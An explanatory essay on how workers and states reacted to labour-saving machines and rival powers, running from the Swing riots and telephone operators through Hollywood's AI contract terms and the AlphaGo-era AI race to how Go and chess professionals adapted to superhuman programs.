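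By this method, each additional recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots, whereas the simple comparison suggests fewer than 0.4. The larger figure should be read with caution because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records caught roughly one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine actual machines, and the effect of each is closer to 0.7 riots. That is still more than double the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

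The link between threshing machines and riots seems to have been weaker where laborers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, presumably because laborers near a town could leave for a factory. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples and they had to use the simple comparison instead. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep.

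Winter unemployment was modestly higher on average in areas with threshers, at 7.6% compared with 5.5% elsewhere. But the workers who lost their winter work lived close together and lost it in the same months. Writing for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth conclude that governments should provide a safety net and other jobs instead of slowing the spread of technology.

The state again sided with the owners. Soldiers put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned men were not hanged.

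### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, connecting telephone calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the country's telephone network. Most operator jobs disappeared, but no unrest like the Swing riots followed.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times. Young women who came of age after the change were as likely to be employed as those who came of age before it, because office and service jobs grew as operators' jobs disappeared. The study also followed individuals from one census to the next and found that women already working as operators did worse. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

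So the absence of a revolt does not mean that nobody was hurt. Operators were also capable of protest. In 1919, those in New England went on strike for better pay, cut off most of the region's telephone service for several days, and won. A second strike in 1923 failed, and their union collapsed soon afterwards, when most of the switches were still to come.

The pace of the change probably mattered too, because AT&T converted one city at a time and operators across the country never faced dismissal together. Many young women also expected to leave the job when they married, and a 19-year-old who had planned to become an operator could learn to type instead. The heaviest losses fell on experienced operators, who were a small part of the workforce in any one city. Feigenbaum and Gross measured employment, not anger, so these reasons for the calm are plausible but untested.

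### What Hollywood's writers bargained for

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike against the major studios. Pay and staffing were the largest issues, but ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and writers feared that studios would generate scripts with AI and hire people cheaply to fix them. The strike ended after 148 days, according to Rutgers.

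The settlement did not ban AI. As WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, it made four main rules:

- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is illegal.

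The first rule protects a writer's pay and credit when a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires her to improve it. Without the rule, the studio could call the job a rewrite, which pays less, and she might have to share the credit. Under the agreement, she counts as the screenplay's first writer and receives the corresponding fee and credit, however good the chatbot's draft is. This removes much of the financial reason to start with a machine's draft.

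The next contract came far more easily. Fortune (2026) describes a surprise deal after a few weeks of talks, and members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The WGA's summary of the terms, which run until May 2030, gives most attention to health insurance, for which the companies agreed to pay an extra $280 million. The contract keeps the protections from 2023 and adds one requiring studios that license writers' work for training AI to notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the license.

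This is a modest gain. Under the contract, published by the WGA, the meeting covers "remuneration, if any", so writers have a right to ask for money with no guarantee of receiving it. A studio must give notice only when an unaffiliated company pays it for a license to train a commercial system that the public can use. A studio that trained a model on its own scripts for its own use would not have to give this notice, although it must still meet the union twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI.

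### Whether machines spread when the losers lack power

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the most important question is who can stop the machine. In *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that the Luddites failed because they had no political influence, and that for most of history workers in their position did better. Rulers feared crowds of unemployed workers and often sided with them. In 1523 the king of Poland forbade craftsmen to devise or use any new invention. In Shanghai in 1876, craft guilds opposed a steam-powered cotton mill so fiercely that local officials refused to support it.

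Britain's government was unusual in siding with the inventors. *The Technology Trap*, Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of Frey's book of the same name, attributes this partly to ministers wanting Britain to dominate world trade. Frey warns that workers, who can now vote, may block machines that would eventually make most people richer.

The four cases give this theory mixed support.

| Case | Other work | Ability to organize | State's position | What happened to the machines |
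|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | scarce in a slump | strong local trades, though unions were illegal | with the owners | spread after local delays |
| Swing rioters, 1830 | scarce far from factory towns | village crowds | with the owners | spread more slowly where people had rioted |
| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | office and service jobs | weak after 1923 | left it to the company | spread city by city |
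| Hollywood writers, 2023 | few jobs with similar pay | strong union | left it to bargaining | studios may use AI under agreed rules |

The Luddites are the best example of workers resisting machines that took over their skills. Few of them could vote, and Parliament had been removing textile workers' protections before the Luddites began attacking machines. In 1809 it repealed old laws that the croppers had used against the gig mill, an earlier finishing machine.

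The Swing rioters had no more votes than the Luddites, but they seem to have slowed the spread of machines. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that in areas with riots, farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades and inventors filed fewer patents. The riots may not be the only reason, since those areas could have differed in other ways, but farmers who had watched a neighbor's barn burn had an obvious reason to keep threshing by hand. Violence worked best against people who could not afford armed guards, such as Yorkshire's small workshop owners, who took down their shearing frames for fear of attack.

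American women won the right to vote nationwide in 1920, just as AT&T began replacing telephone operators. The vote did not help the operators, who never became a political force on the issue. The writers won their terms without any new law, because the studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for the people who wrote them.

Frey's theory therefore works better if "power" means any means of making the machine expensive for its owner, including strikes and threats as well as votes. But this broader version can easily become circular, because one can always infer the workers' power from whether the machine spread. A fair test would measure their power beforehand, for example by counting union members or voters. On that test, the theory would have predicted the outcome for the writers' union but not for the Swing rioters.

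### Cheaper or better

The machines that these workers lost to may have been cheaper without doing better work. The knitters called stockings cut from cloth a fraud because they looked like the real thing but were worth much less. A Nottingham newspaper that Randall quotes described them as "deceptive to the eye". Binfield writes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth, and Byron told the Lords that the work of the new knitting frames was "inferior in quality".

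Workers had a motive to exaggerate their complaints about quality. Such complaints attract more sympathy than complaints about wages, and the knitters also had a legal reason to make them, since they believed a royal charter from the 1600s allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Customers bought the cheap stockings anyway. Some were fooled, but others must have preferred two poor pairs to one good pair, and for them the machine was an improvement.

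The argument also fails for the threshing machine, which did the same job as a man with a flail at least five times as fast. Laborers could object to losing their winter wages without believing that the machine produced worse grain.

In all these cases, the machine only had to be good enough and cheap enough to take somebody's work. They are therefore good evidence of how people react to losing income, but much weaker evidence of how people react when a machine surpasses the best of them. A cropper could lose his livelihood and still believe, correctly, that nobody finished cloth better than he did, but an illustrator or programmer may soon not have that comfort.

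### Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026

Video game performers ended an 11-month strike over AI in the summer of 2025. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules requiring companies to get a performer's consent before digitally copying her voice or movements, and to disclose how they use the copy. Performers can also withdraw their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing dialogue in a striking actor's voice, making the strike much less effective. The performers were defending their income and control over their own voices, and did not object to AI because it acts better than they do.

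Writers make a similar complaint. Written By, the WGA's magazine, describes AI models as built on "the mass theft of writers' work". A studio could meet that objection by paying for the work or not using it, even if the resulting model wrote better than any union member. Writers may also be troubled by how well AI writes, but a union can't negotiate over that as it can over payment.

Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI models, comes mostly from neighbors. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge proposed complex called Project Blue. Residents of the desert city had objected mainly to the water and electricity it would use, and they might have fought a factory with the same needs just as hard. As in 1830, the losses were concentrated on one place, but these opponents could vote and their council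 could veto the annexation. The developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits, where the council had no veto, using a cooling system that needs much less water. This addressed the residents' objection about water but not the one about electricity.

Local campaigns can also attract people who dislike AI for other reasons. A copywriter who has lost her clients to a chatbot may talk about water at a public hearing because that is an issue the council can vote on.

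A few people have turned to violence. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people burned several driverless Waymo taxis, which may have been little more than convenient targets. Binfield similarly argues that the Luddites attacked machines partly because they could not reach the causes of hunger. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". It is unclear from the note whether the shooter objected to the use of power or water, or to AI itself.

 

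Days after the Indianapolis shooting, police in San Francisco arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threatening the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction caused by AI. If their account is right, he was reacting to what AI might become able to do, so a better contract or a lower water bill would not have satisfied him.

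## How states responded to rivals that moved ahead

British ministers sided with machine owners against the Luddites partly because they wanted Britain to dominate world trade. If a government keeps a machine out of its own workshops, other countries can still use it and may grow richer or better armed as a result.

A state that falls behind a rival can shut it out, copy what made it strong, compete with it, or reach an agreement with it. Most do several of these at once. For two centuries, Japan allowed only Chinese and Dutch ships to trade at Nagasaki, its one major open port, a policy that was easy to maintain while no foreign navy was trying to get in. In 1858, with British and French forces attacking from the sea, China ceded its land north of the Amur River to Russia to avoid a second war.

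### Japan and China after the gunships

Britain defeated China with a small force in the Opium War of 1839–42. In 1853, American warships entered the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports or face war. China and Japan both signed treaties that gave up control of their tariffs and exempted foreigners from local law. But by 1895 Japan was strong enough to defeat China. The table draws on *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), which seeks to explain why the two countries fared so differently.

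| | Japan | Qing China |
|---|---|---|
| First shock | 1853 | 1839–42 |
| Early response | a modern navy and plans for a railway | from 1861, arsenals, shipyards, mines, telegraphs and language schools |
| Broad reform | 1871–73: new currency, land tax, public schools, conscription | from 1901: government, army, schools |
| Time from shock to broad reform | about 20 years | about 60 years |
| Elites with most to lose | regional lords and samurai | the imperial court and conservative officials |

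Ordinary people resisted reform in both Japan and China, although the usual explanation is that Japan was eager to learn from the West and China was not. Chinese officials tore up the country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometers long, in 1877 amid local unrest. In parts of Japan, a rumor spread that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph lines to foreigners who drank it. Some Japanese uprisings of the 1870s involved as many as 100,000 farmers. The government crushed these uprisings and often executed the leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of a farm's value and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

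Men from Satsuma and Choshu, two domains that Western ships had bombarded, led the coalition that overthrew Japan's old government in 1868. They had campaigned to expel the foreigners, but once in power they copied them. They also abolished the domains, took away the samurai's swords and replaced their rice stipends with government bonds, although many of them were samurai. They could accept these losses because they now ran a national government. Other samurai resented the changes and rebelled, for the last time in 1877, but the government defeated them.

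China's court needed strong provincial officials to defend the coast but feared that they would break away, so it quietly encouraged scholars to denounce them. When conservatives called the general Zeng Guofan a traitor in 1870 for appeasing the West, the court did not defend him. Its fear of the provinces proved justified. The reforms after 1901 created provincial assemblies, which helped to bring down the dynasty in 1911–12 by declaring independence.

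Koyama and colleagues trace these attitudes to the size of the two countries. They picture a country as a line of length *χ*, with enemies of strength *A* and *B* at its ends. A government has strength *M* at its base, which falls by *β* with each unit of distance, while an invader's strength falls by *α*. The government survives if it leaves no stretch longer than *δ* unprotected. To hold off both enemies, a single government needs

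*M* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + *βχ*/2 − (*α* + *β*)*δ*

A single government therefore needs to be stronger in a longer country. Two governments, each guarding one end, need strengths of only *A* − *αδ* and *B* − *αδ*, whatever the country's length. Suppose that a government of strength *M* costs *M*² + 1, both enemies have strength 4, *α* and *β* are 1, and *δ* is 0.5. In a country of length 2, one government costs 17 and two cost 26.5 in total. In a country of length 6, one costs 37 and two still cost 26.5. So when threats appeared on both sides, Japan had reason to unite, and China had reason to hand power to its provinces. Reform was also harder in China because schools and land surveys need officials everywhere, and a large country that concentrates its strength at the edges has few officials in the middle.

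The model was built after the outcome was known, and Japan and China differed in more than size. Japan's new rulers shared a background as samurai administrators, while China's Manchu court and its Han Chinese subjects increasingly distrusted each other. Still, the model helps explain how leaders facing the same gunships could reach different conclusions without being foolish.

### Whether Sputnik frightened the public

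The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Americans were used to answering polls by then, whereas no pollster had asked Japanese farmers about the telegraph. Sputnik is therefore a much better test than the Japanese case of whether the public and elites react alike.

Popular histories describe a national panic after the launch of Sputnik. Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, writes that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the mood, and compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. A year after the launch, the social psychologist Donald Michael reached nearly the opposite conclusion, saying in the seminar record *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington and not among the general public.

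Michael had polls to support him. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked how the United States compared with Russia, 13% said it had fallen dangerously behind, 36% said it was behind but would catch up, and 46% said it was at least level. Gallup found that only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65% thought their country could put up a satellite within 30 days, though it took nearly four months. People in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, mostly responded to a reporter with a grin and a joke.

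Nearly half of the Opinion Research sample believed that their country was behind, so these polls do not show indifference. The journalist Samuel Lubell interviewed people in New Jersey and sensed misgivings under their apparent calm. RussianSpaceWeb cites a University of Michigan survey in which 26% of Americans thought just after the launch that Russian science was superior.

Some people may also have been calm because they didn't understand what had happened. In Baltimore, 60% of people had heard of satellites, but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were, and press coverage barely changed this. Politicians and generals reacted differently partly because they had different interests, and partly because they knew that a rocket able to launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear bomb to an American city.

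Elites disagreed, largely according to whether their party held the White House. NASA's history of the period recounts that President Eisenhower told reporters the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". In private, his deputy defense secretary argued that the Soviets had done the United States a favor, because their satellite had crossed borders without protest and so set a useful precedent for American spy satellites. Senator Richard Russell, a Democrat, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrote that the sky over his ranch had come to seem "almost alien". An aide recalled that he began planning a public investigation that night. Johnson saw an issue that mattered to the nation and could help his party and his career.

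Each group could then treat the others' alarm as evidence. Michael thought Washington relied on newspapers and mistook the volume of coverage for public feeling. An informal U.S. Information Agency study, made less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch and summarized by NASA, concluded that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more worried. Even the Soviet leaders had been slow to see what they had achieved. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* notes their lack of enthusiasm at the time.

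### What Sputnik paid for

In December 1957, an American rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in a televised launch. The army put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit on January 31, 1958. Eisenhower, who had resisted calls for a large new department of science, agreed to a civilian space agency, and NASA opened on October 1, less than a year after Sputnik.

Congress also funded education through the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958), which authorized $47.5 million for student loans in the first year, rising to $90 million in the fourth. The act authorized 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years and another $70 million a year, mainly for equipment to teach science, mathematics and foreign languages. Krettek, in *A Report from Washington*, gives an estimated cost of $887 million for the whole program, but Congress appropriated only $40 million to start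 it. The loan fund received $6 million of the $47.5 million authorized, enough for about 11,000 students.

Carl Elliott, a congressman from Alabama, was already holding hearings on education when he heard about Sputnik. "This is our chance to do something," he told an aide, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, with suggesting that an education bill would pass more easily as a defense measure. Elliott and Senator Lister Hill renamed their bill to present it as one. Many Americans had distrusted federal involvement in schools, and the resulting act still forbade federal officials to control what schools taught.

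To mount a large response, officials needed a rival's widely known success and a plan they had already wanted to carry out, but not public panic.

### American alarm about Japan in the 1980s

Many American workers blamed Japanese cars for layoffs, whereas Sputnik had not eliminated any jobs in Detroit. In 1982 two white men from the car industry, one of them laid off, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death after a fight in a Detroit-area club. A witness said one of the men had blamed people like Chin for putting Americans out of work.

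The American government tried to limit Japanese competition. Under its pressure, Japan agreed in 1981 to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States. Japanese companies responded by sending more expensive models and building factories in America. In 1986 Japan promised to stop selling computer chips below cost and to open its own market to foreign ones. President Reagan decided that Japan had not kept its promise and in 1987 put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics and other goods.

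In the 1980s, Americans copied Japanese methods while competing with Japanese companies. General Motors opened a joint factory with Toyota in California in 1984, partly to learn how Toyota built cars so well. From 1987, the Defense Department paid about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research partnership of American chipmakers that were losing market share to Japanese companies.

In a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, 68% of Americans called Japan's economy a greater threat to their country's future than the Soviet military, while 22% said the opposite. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations found in 1990 that around six in ten members of the public, and about as many leaders, saw Japan's economic power as a critical threat. By then Japan's stock market was collapsing, and its economy grew slowly for the rest of the decade. In 1994 only about two in ten leaders still saw a critical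 threat. The share of the public who did had hardly changed by then, but it fell to about three in ten by 2002.

Unlike Sputnik in 1957, Japan's economic rise in the 1980s clearly alarmed the American public, probably because it threatened wages. Leaders calmed down sooner than the public, perhaps because they followed Japan's economy more closely. America's trade deficit with Japan, the original grievance, was larger in 2000 than in the late 1980s, but Americans seem to have minded Japan's exports much less once they stopped expecting Japan to overtake them.

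### South Korea and China after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, built by an American-owned company, beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. Two days after the match, the South Korean government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI, according to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*. President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late".

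The president's words and the timing are good evidence that the match mattered. But officials had probably been working on some of the trillion-won program already, since two days is too short to design it from scratch. The "fourth industrial revolution", the slogan under which South Korea pursued AI for years, came from the World Economic Forum's meeting that January. The Japan Science and Technology Agency names both the forum and AlphaGo as reasons the idea took hold.

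The spending is also hard to trace. Korea Exposé reports that after the match Park's government put 20.2 billion won into public-private AI projects, about a fiftieth of the sum announced, though the two figures may cover different spending. Nearly ten years later, Asia Business Daily's column *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'* asked why the country had failed to make full use of the shock. By then the government was preparing to distribute Nvidia's AI chips to companies and universities from February 2026, hoping to join the world's top three AI powers.

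Many writers call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The phrase comes from two professors who had advised on the national AI plan that China issued on July 20, 2017. The *New York Times* first published their account without naming them, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI when a Western machine beat the best Asian players at Go* repeats it. Under the plan, China would become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) a year.

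Other evidence supports the professors' view. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reports that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" rose more after Lee Sedol's defeat than at any other time in 2016. In April 2016, military thinkers held a workshop on what the match implied for command in war. De Seta recounts that the authorities banned live coverage, even in text, when AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* points out that the national plan came less than two months after Ke's last defeat.

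The two-month interval proves little, because a plan involving so many ministries must have taken longer to write. Ding traces the plan's main elements to a 2006 science program and finds that the Chinese military was already investing more in AI after the United States announced a new defense strategy in 2014. In July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat, China published a list of 15 scientific "megaprojects" for 2030 that did not include AI. Officials added it the following February. By then the Obama administration had published several reports on AI, which Chinese planners studied closely, so they may have been responding to Washington as much as to Lee's defeat.

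Domestic politics played a part too. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) argue that China's science ministry was losing influence and used AI to make itself relevant again. They also describe aims unrelated to foreign rivals, such as dealing with the cost of caring for an aging population.

China would very likely have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo. The match probably made the subject more urgent and gave the plan's supporters an example that every official understood. Kai-Fu Lee, the technology investor who wrote *AI Superpowers*, thought the excitement did not quite match America's reaction to Sputnik. But if Michael was right about 1957, the two reactions were more similar than they seem, because in both countries the shock was greatest among officials and helped existing plans.

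### The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as the best then available from OpenAI. The release surprised the United States, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Microsoft's response was typical in that it accepted DeepSeek's R1 model but distrusted the company. Within two weeks it was offering R1 to customers on its own computers. But in May its president, Brad Smith, told senators that Microsoft did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, because their data might go to China and Chinese propaganda might influence the answers.

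The White House's July 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, proposed faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations, wider use of AI in government, including the military, and stricter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In August, China's cabinet set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. Writing in the *People's Daily* the next day, Zhang and Huo (2025), a leading computer scientist and a government planning official, called for self-reliance and practical applications. Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, even though Chinese chips were less capable.

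Neither country shut the other out completely. In December 2025 the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters and critics of the decision both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but supporters argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while critics argued that they would help a rival catch up.

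### Why a race makes governments accept AI

A government may have serious doubts about a powerful AI system and still build it. In a hypothetical example, two governments each expect such a system to bring their country benefits worth 3 and harms worth 5. If neither builds it, both score 0. A government that builds it scores −2, and one that doesn't build it while its rival does scores −4.

Each government would prefer that nobody built the system. But a government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* expects to score −4*p* if it holds back, which is worse than the −2 it would score by building whenever *p* is above one half. Two governments that agree about the harm can therefore both build only because each doubts the other, and inspections that reassured both sides would be enough to stop them. If having the system alone were worth an extra 3, a government would score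 +1 by building while its rival held back. It would then be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the rival completely, so an agreement would also need penalties.

This helps explain why governments promote AI in schools, offices and armies while warning about the country that makes the competing version. It doesn't explain all of their enthusiasm, since Ding considered economic benefit the main and most immediate reason for China's interest in AI, and a country with no rivals would still want cheaper medical care. People who want something for other reasons also have an incentive to describe it as part of the race, as McClure did with student loans. An AI company that would like fewer rules has a motive to say that rules help China, whether or not that is true.

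Racing another country is different from competing with AI itself. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans feared the rival state, not being outdone by the satellite, and launching their own satellite relieved some of the pressure. A rival state can also sign a treaty, or fall behind as Japan did.

Catching up with rival states does not help people who mind being surpassed by the machine. If South Korea builds the world's best AI, its government will have caught up with its rivals, but Lee Sedol will still be unable to beat a Go program. For people who fear that AI could escape human control, a second country with a powerful system adds to the danger, even if it is their own.

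## How chess and Go players adapted to unbeatable programs

Like Lee Sedol, every Go professional now faces programs they cannot beat. Chess masters have faced them since soon after 1997, when a computer beat the world champion. Few other experts have lived for so long with machines that do the central part of their work better than they can.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Go has far more possible positions than chess, which is one reason programs took about two decades longer to master it.

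### Kasparov and Lee Sedol

Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and won the first game of their rematch in New York in May 1997. In the second game, the computer passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet move that Kasparov thought only a strong human would choose. He resigned, and analysts soon concluded that he might have drawn. He never recovered his composure, and he lost the match 3½ to 2½.

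Kasparov suggested that a person had intervened during the game, and demanded the computer's logs. IBM denied it, declined another match and retired the machine, none of which eased his suspicions. The company later published the logs. Twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov withdrew the accusation. After reviewing the games with modern chess programs, called engines, he respected IBM's team more and thought he had played worse than he had believed.

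Lee Sedol agreed to play his 2016 match against AlphaGo because it sounded fun, and "with the presumption that I was going to win", he recalls in a *New York Times* interview carried in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. He told reporters that he would not trade his one win "for anything else in the world", according to Fortune (2016). He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer enjoy the game.

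Lee had seen Go as an art in which players express their personalities, so AlphaGo beat him at the thing he most identified with. Tesser's self-evaluation model predicts that this kind of defeat is the most painful. But Lee's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, still plays even though the match shocked him too. He trains with AI and told the *Times* that players were trying to close the gap but were a long way behind.

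Lee's public comments in 2026 were more cheerful, though still mixed. In March he demonstrated a Go program at an AI company's event in the hotel where he had played AlphaGo, and spoke of a new era of collaboration. Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that he also described his private games against AI since retiring. He had never tried playing without a handicap, and had lost even with a two-stone head start. In September, according to the Korean *Financial News* article *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (2026), he compared the gap between himself and today's best player, Shin Jinseo, to that between heaven and earth. He made some of his warmest remarks about AI at events hosted by companies that sell it. In another interview, he said that his reason for playing Go has vanished.

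### Whether professionals became better players

Lee's remark about Shin Jinseo suggests that people have learned from the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this with more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. (The researcher, Minkyu Shin, is not the player.)

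To judge a move, the researchers gave the position to KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, and had it choose a move. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after its move and after the player's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would leave the player with a 54% chance and the player's own move left 51%, the player's move scores 97. KataGo examined 10,000 continuations for each decision, about 58 billion in all.

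Researchers were surprised to find that the quality of professional Go play hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Their estimates account for differences between individual players, so the rise does not simply reflect stronger newcomers.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50. Novelty jumped after the programs arrived, even though it should tend to fall over time as each game adds to the known sequences.

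The table combines the paper's estimates of move quality. The figures are percentage points of winning chances, relative to ordinary moves before AI, which are set at zero.

| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before AI, departing from known sequences of moves usually put a player at a disadvantage, but afterwards that disadvantage almost disappeared. This fits the idea that the programs freed players to try better moves that tradition had discouraged, though players may also have become bolder and better for separate reasons.

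Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorized what the programs do. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also improved in moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has already become new and players have no memorized answer to recall. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the records as if they had come before 2016, so that a sequence copied from a program would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

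These tests don't rule out memorizing. A player who has learned the program's second-ranked move, for example, would pass the first test. But the researchers claim only that memorizing cannot be the whole explanation, which seems right.

How much the improvement matters is harder to judge. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show a minimal effect. But an extra 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves, against an opponent who had not improved. KataGo's estimates, however, assume that somebody as good as KataGo will finish the game. Professional games usually last more than 200 moves, and people make many mistakes after the 60 that the study covers, so a small early lead is worth less to them than to a program.

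An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), suggests that seeing a stronger player's moves was not enough for Go professionals to improve. It examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. In the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, when players could study only the moves it had made, they did not clearly improve. They did after October 2017, when free programs let them try any move, see the program's reply and watch the estimated chance of winning change. Part of the delay may have been the time it takes to relearn a game, and the study had no comparison group of professionals without AI.

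### Openings that look alike

Players describe the years since 2016 less happily than the statistics would suggest. Michelle Kim reported on them for *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026 (text also in Griffin 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). Shin Jinseo, whom fans call "Shintelligence", starts each morning with KataGo, which marks its top move with a blue spot, and tries to work out why it chose that point. A 2022 study found that 37.5% of his moves matched the AI's, compared with an average of 28.5% among the players studied.

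Go players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves. Now many professionals memorize the same efficient openings, and the real contest begins in the middle of the game, which has too many possibilities to memorize. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2017, said in 2021 that the repetition was "very tiring and painful to watch". Lee describes modern training as copying from an answer key.

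Openings could have become both more novel and more alike for two reasons. The data in the 2023 study end in 2021, so players may have converged since. The study also counts two games with the same four corner patterns as different sequences if the players took the corners in a different order. Go players often settle one corner of the board at a time, so fans might find a game tedious even when its sequence is new.

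The American Go teacher Nate Morse is more positive in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz. He thinks the main lesson from AI was that a player can abandon any standard pattern halfway if something elsewhere on the board matters more. Openings therefore depend more on principles and less on long memorized sequences than they used to. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go in South Korea, told Kim that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the AI's moves. The programs show which move is better and by how much, but not why.

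Kim Chae-young, one of the best female Go players, learned the game from her father, who was also a professional. She says AI showed her that the intuition she had built up over years was wrong, and that she had to start again. But AI also helped her. The best training used to take place among strong male players, in circles that women found hard to enter, whereas anyone can now download the Go program KataGo. She also learned from AI how often famous men make mistakes, and said that "AI broke the psychological barrier."

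In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international Go tournament, where she lost to Shin Jinseo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs as the only woman in the competition. It is plausible that free Go programs particularly helped women, because they should most help players who had the least access to human teachers. But these are two exceptional players, and comparing many women's and men's results before and after 2017 would provide better evidence.

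It is less clear whether AI has made players more equal in general. Kim's feature reports that it has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. Lee expected the same but told a business forum in July 2026 that "the opposite happened", according to Jo (2026), in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo" Lee Sedol Says AI Will*. He said lower-ranked players now find it almost impossible to beat the best players, because the best understand and use AI better. Both accounts could be true if players have become more equal in the opening but less equal in the difficult middle of the game.

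### Keeping the engine out of the game

Chess and Go organizers kept professional contests going by reserving them for people. This made them a human-only category, meaning a contest, prize, job or label that machines cannot enter however good they are. Programs used to be allowed into some human chess tournaments. In 1988 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, tied for first place with a grandmaster at a tournament in California, but it was not eligible for the prize money, which went to the grandmaster. In 2000 the organizers of the Dutch chess championship let the program Fritz compete, and several players objected. Engines now play each other in separate competitions.

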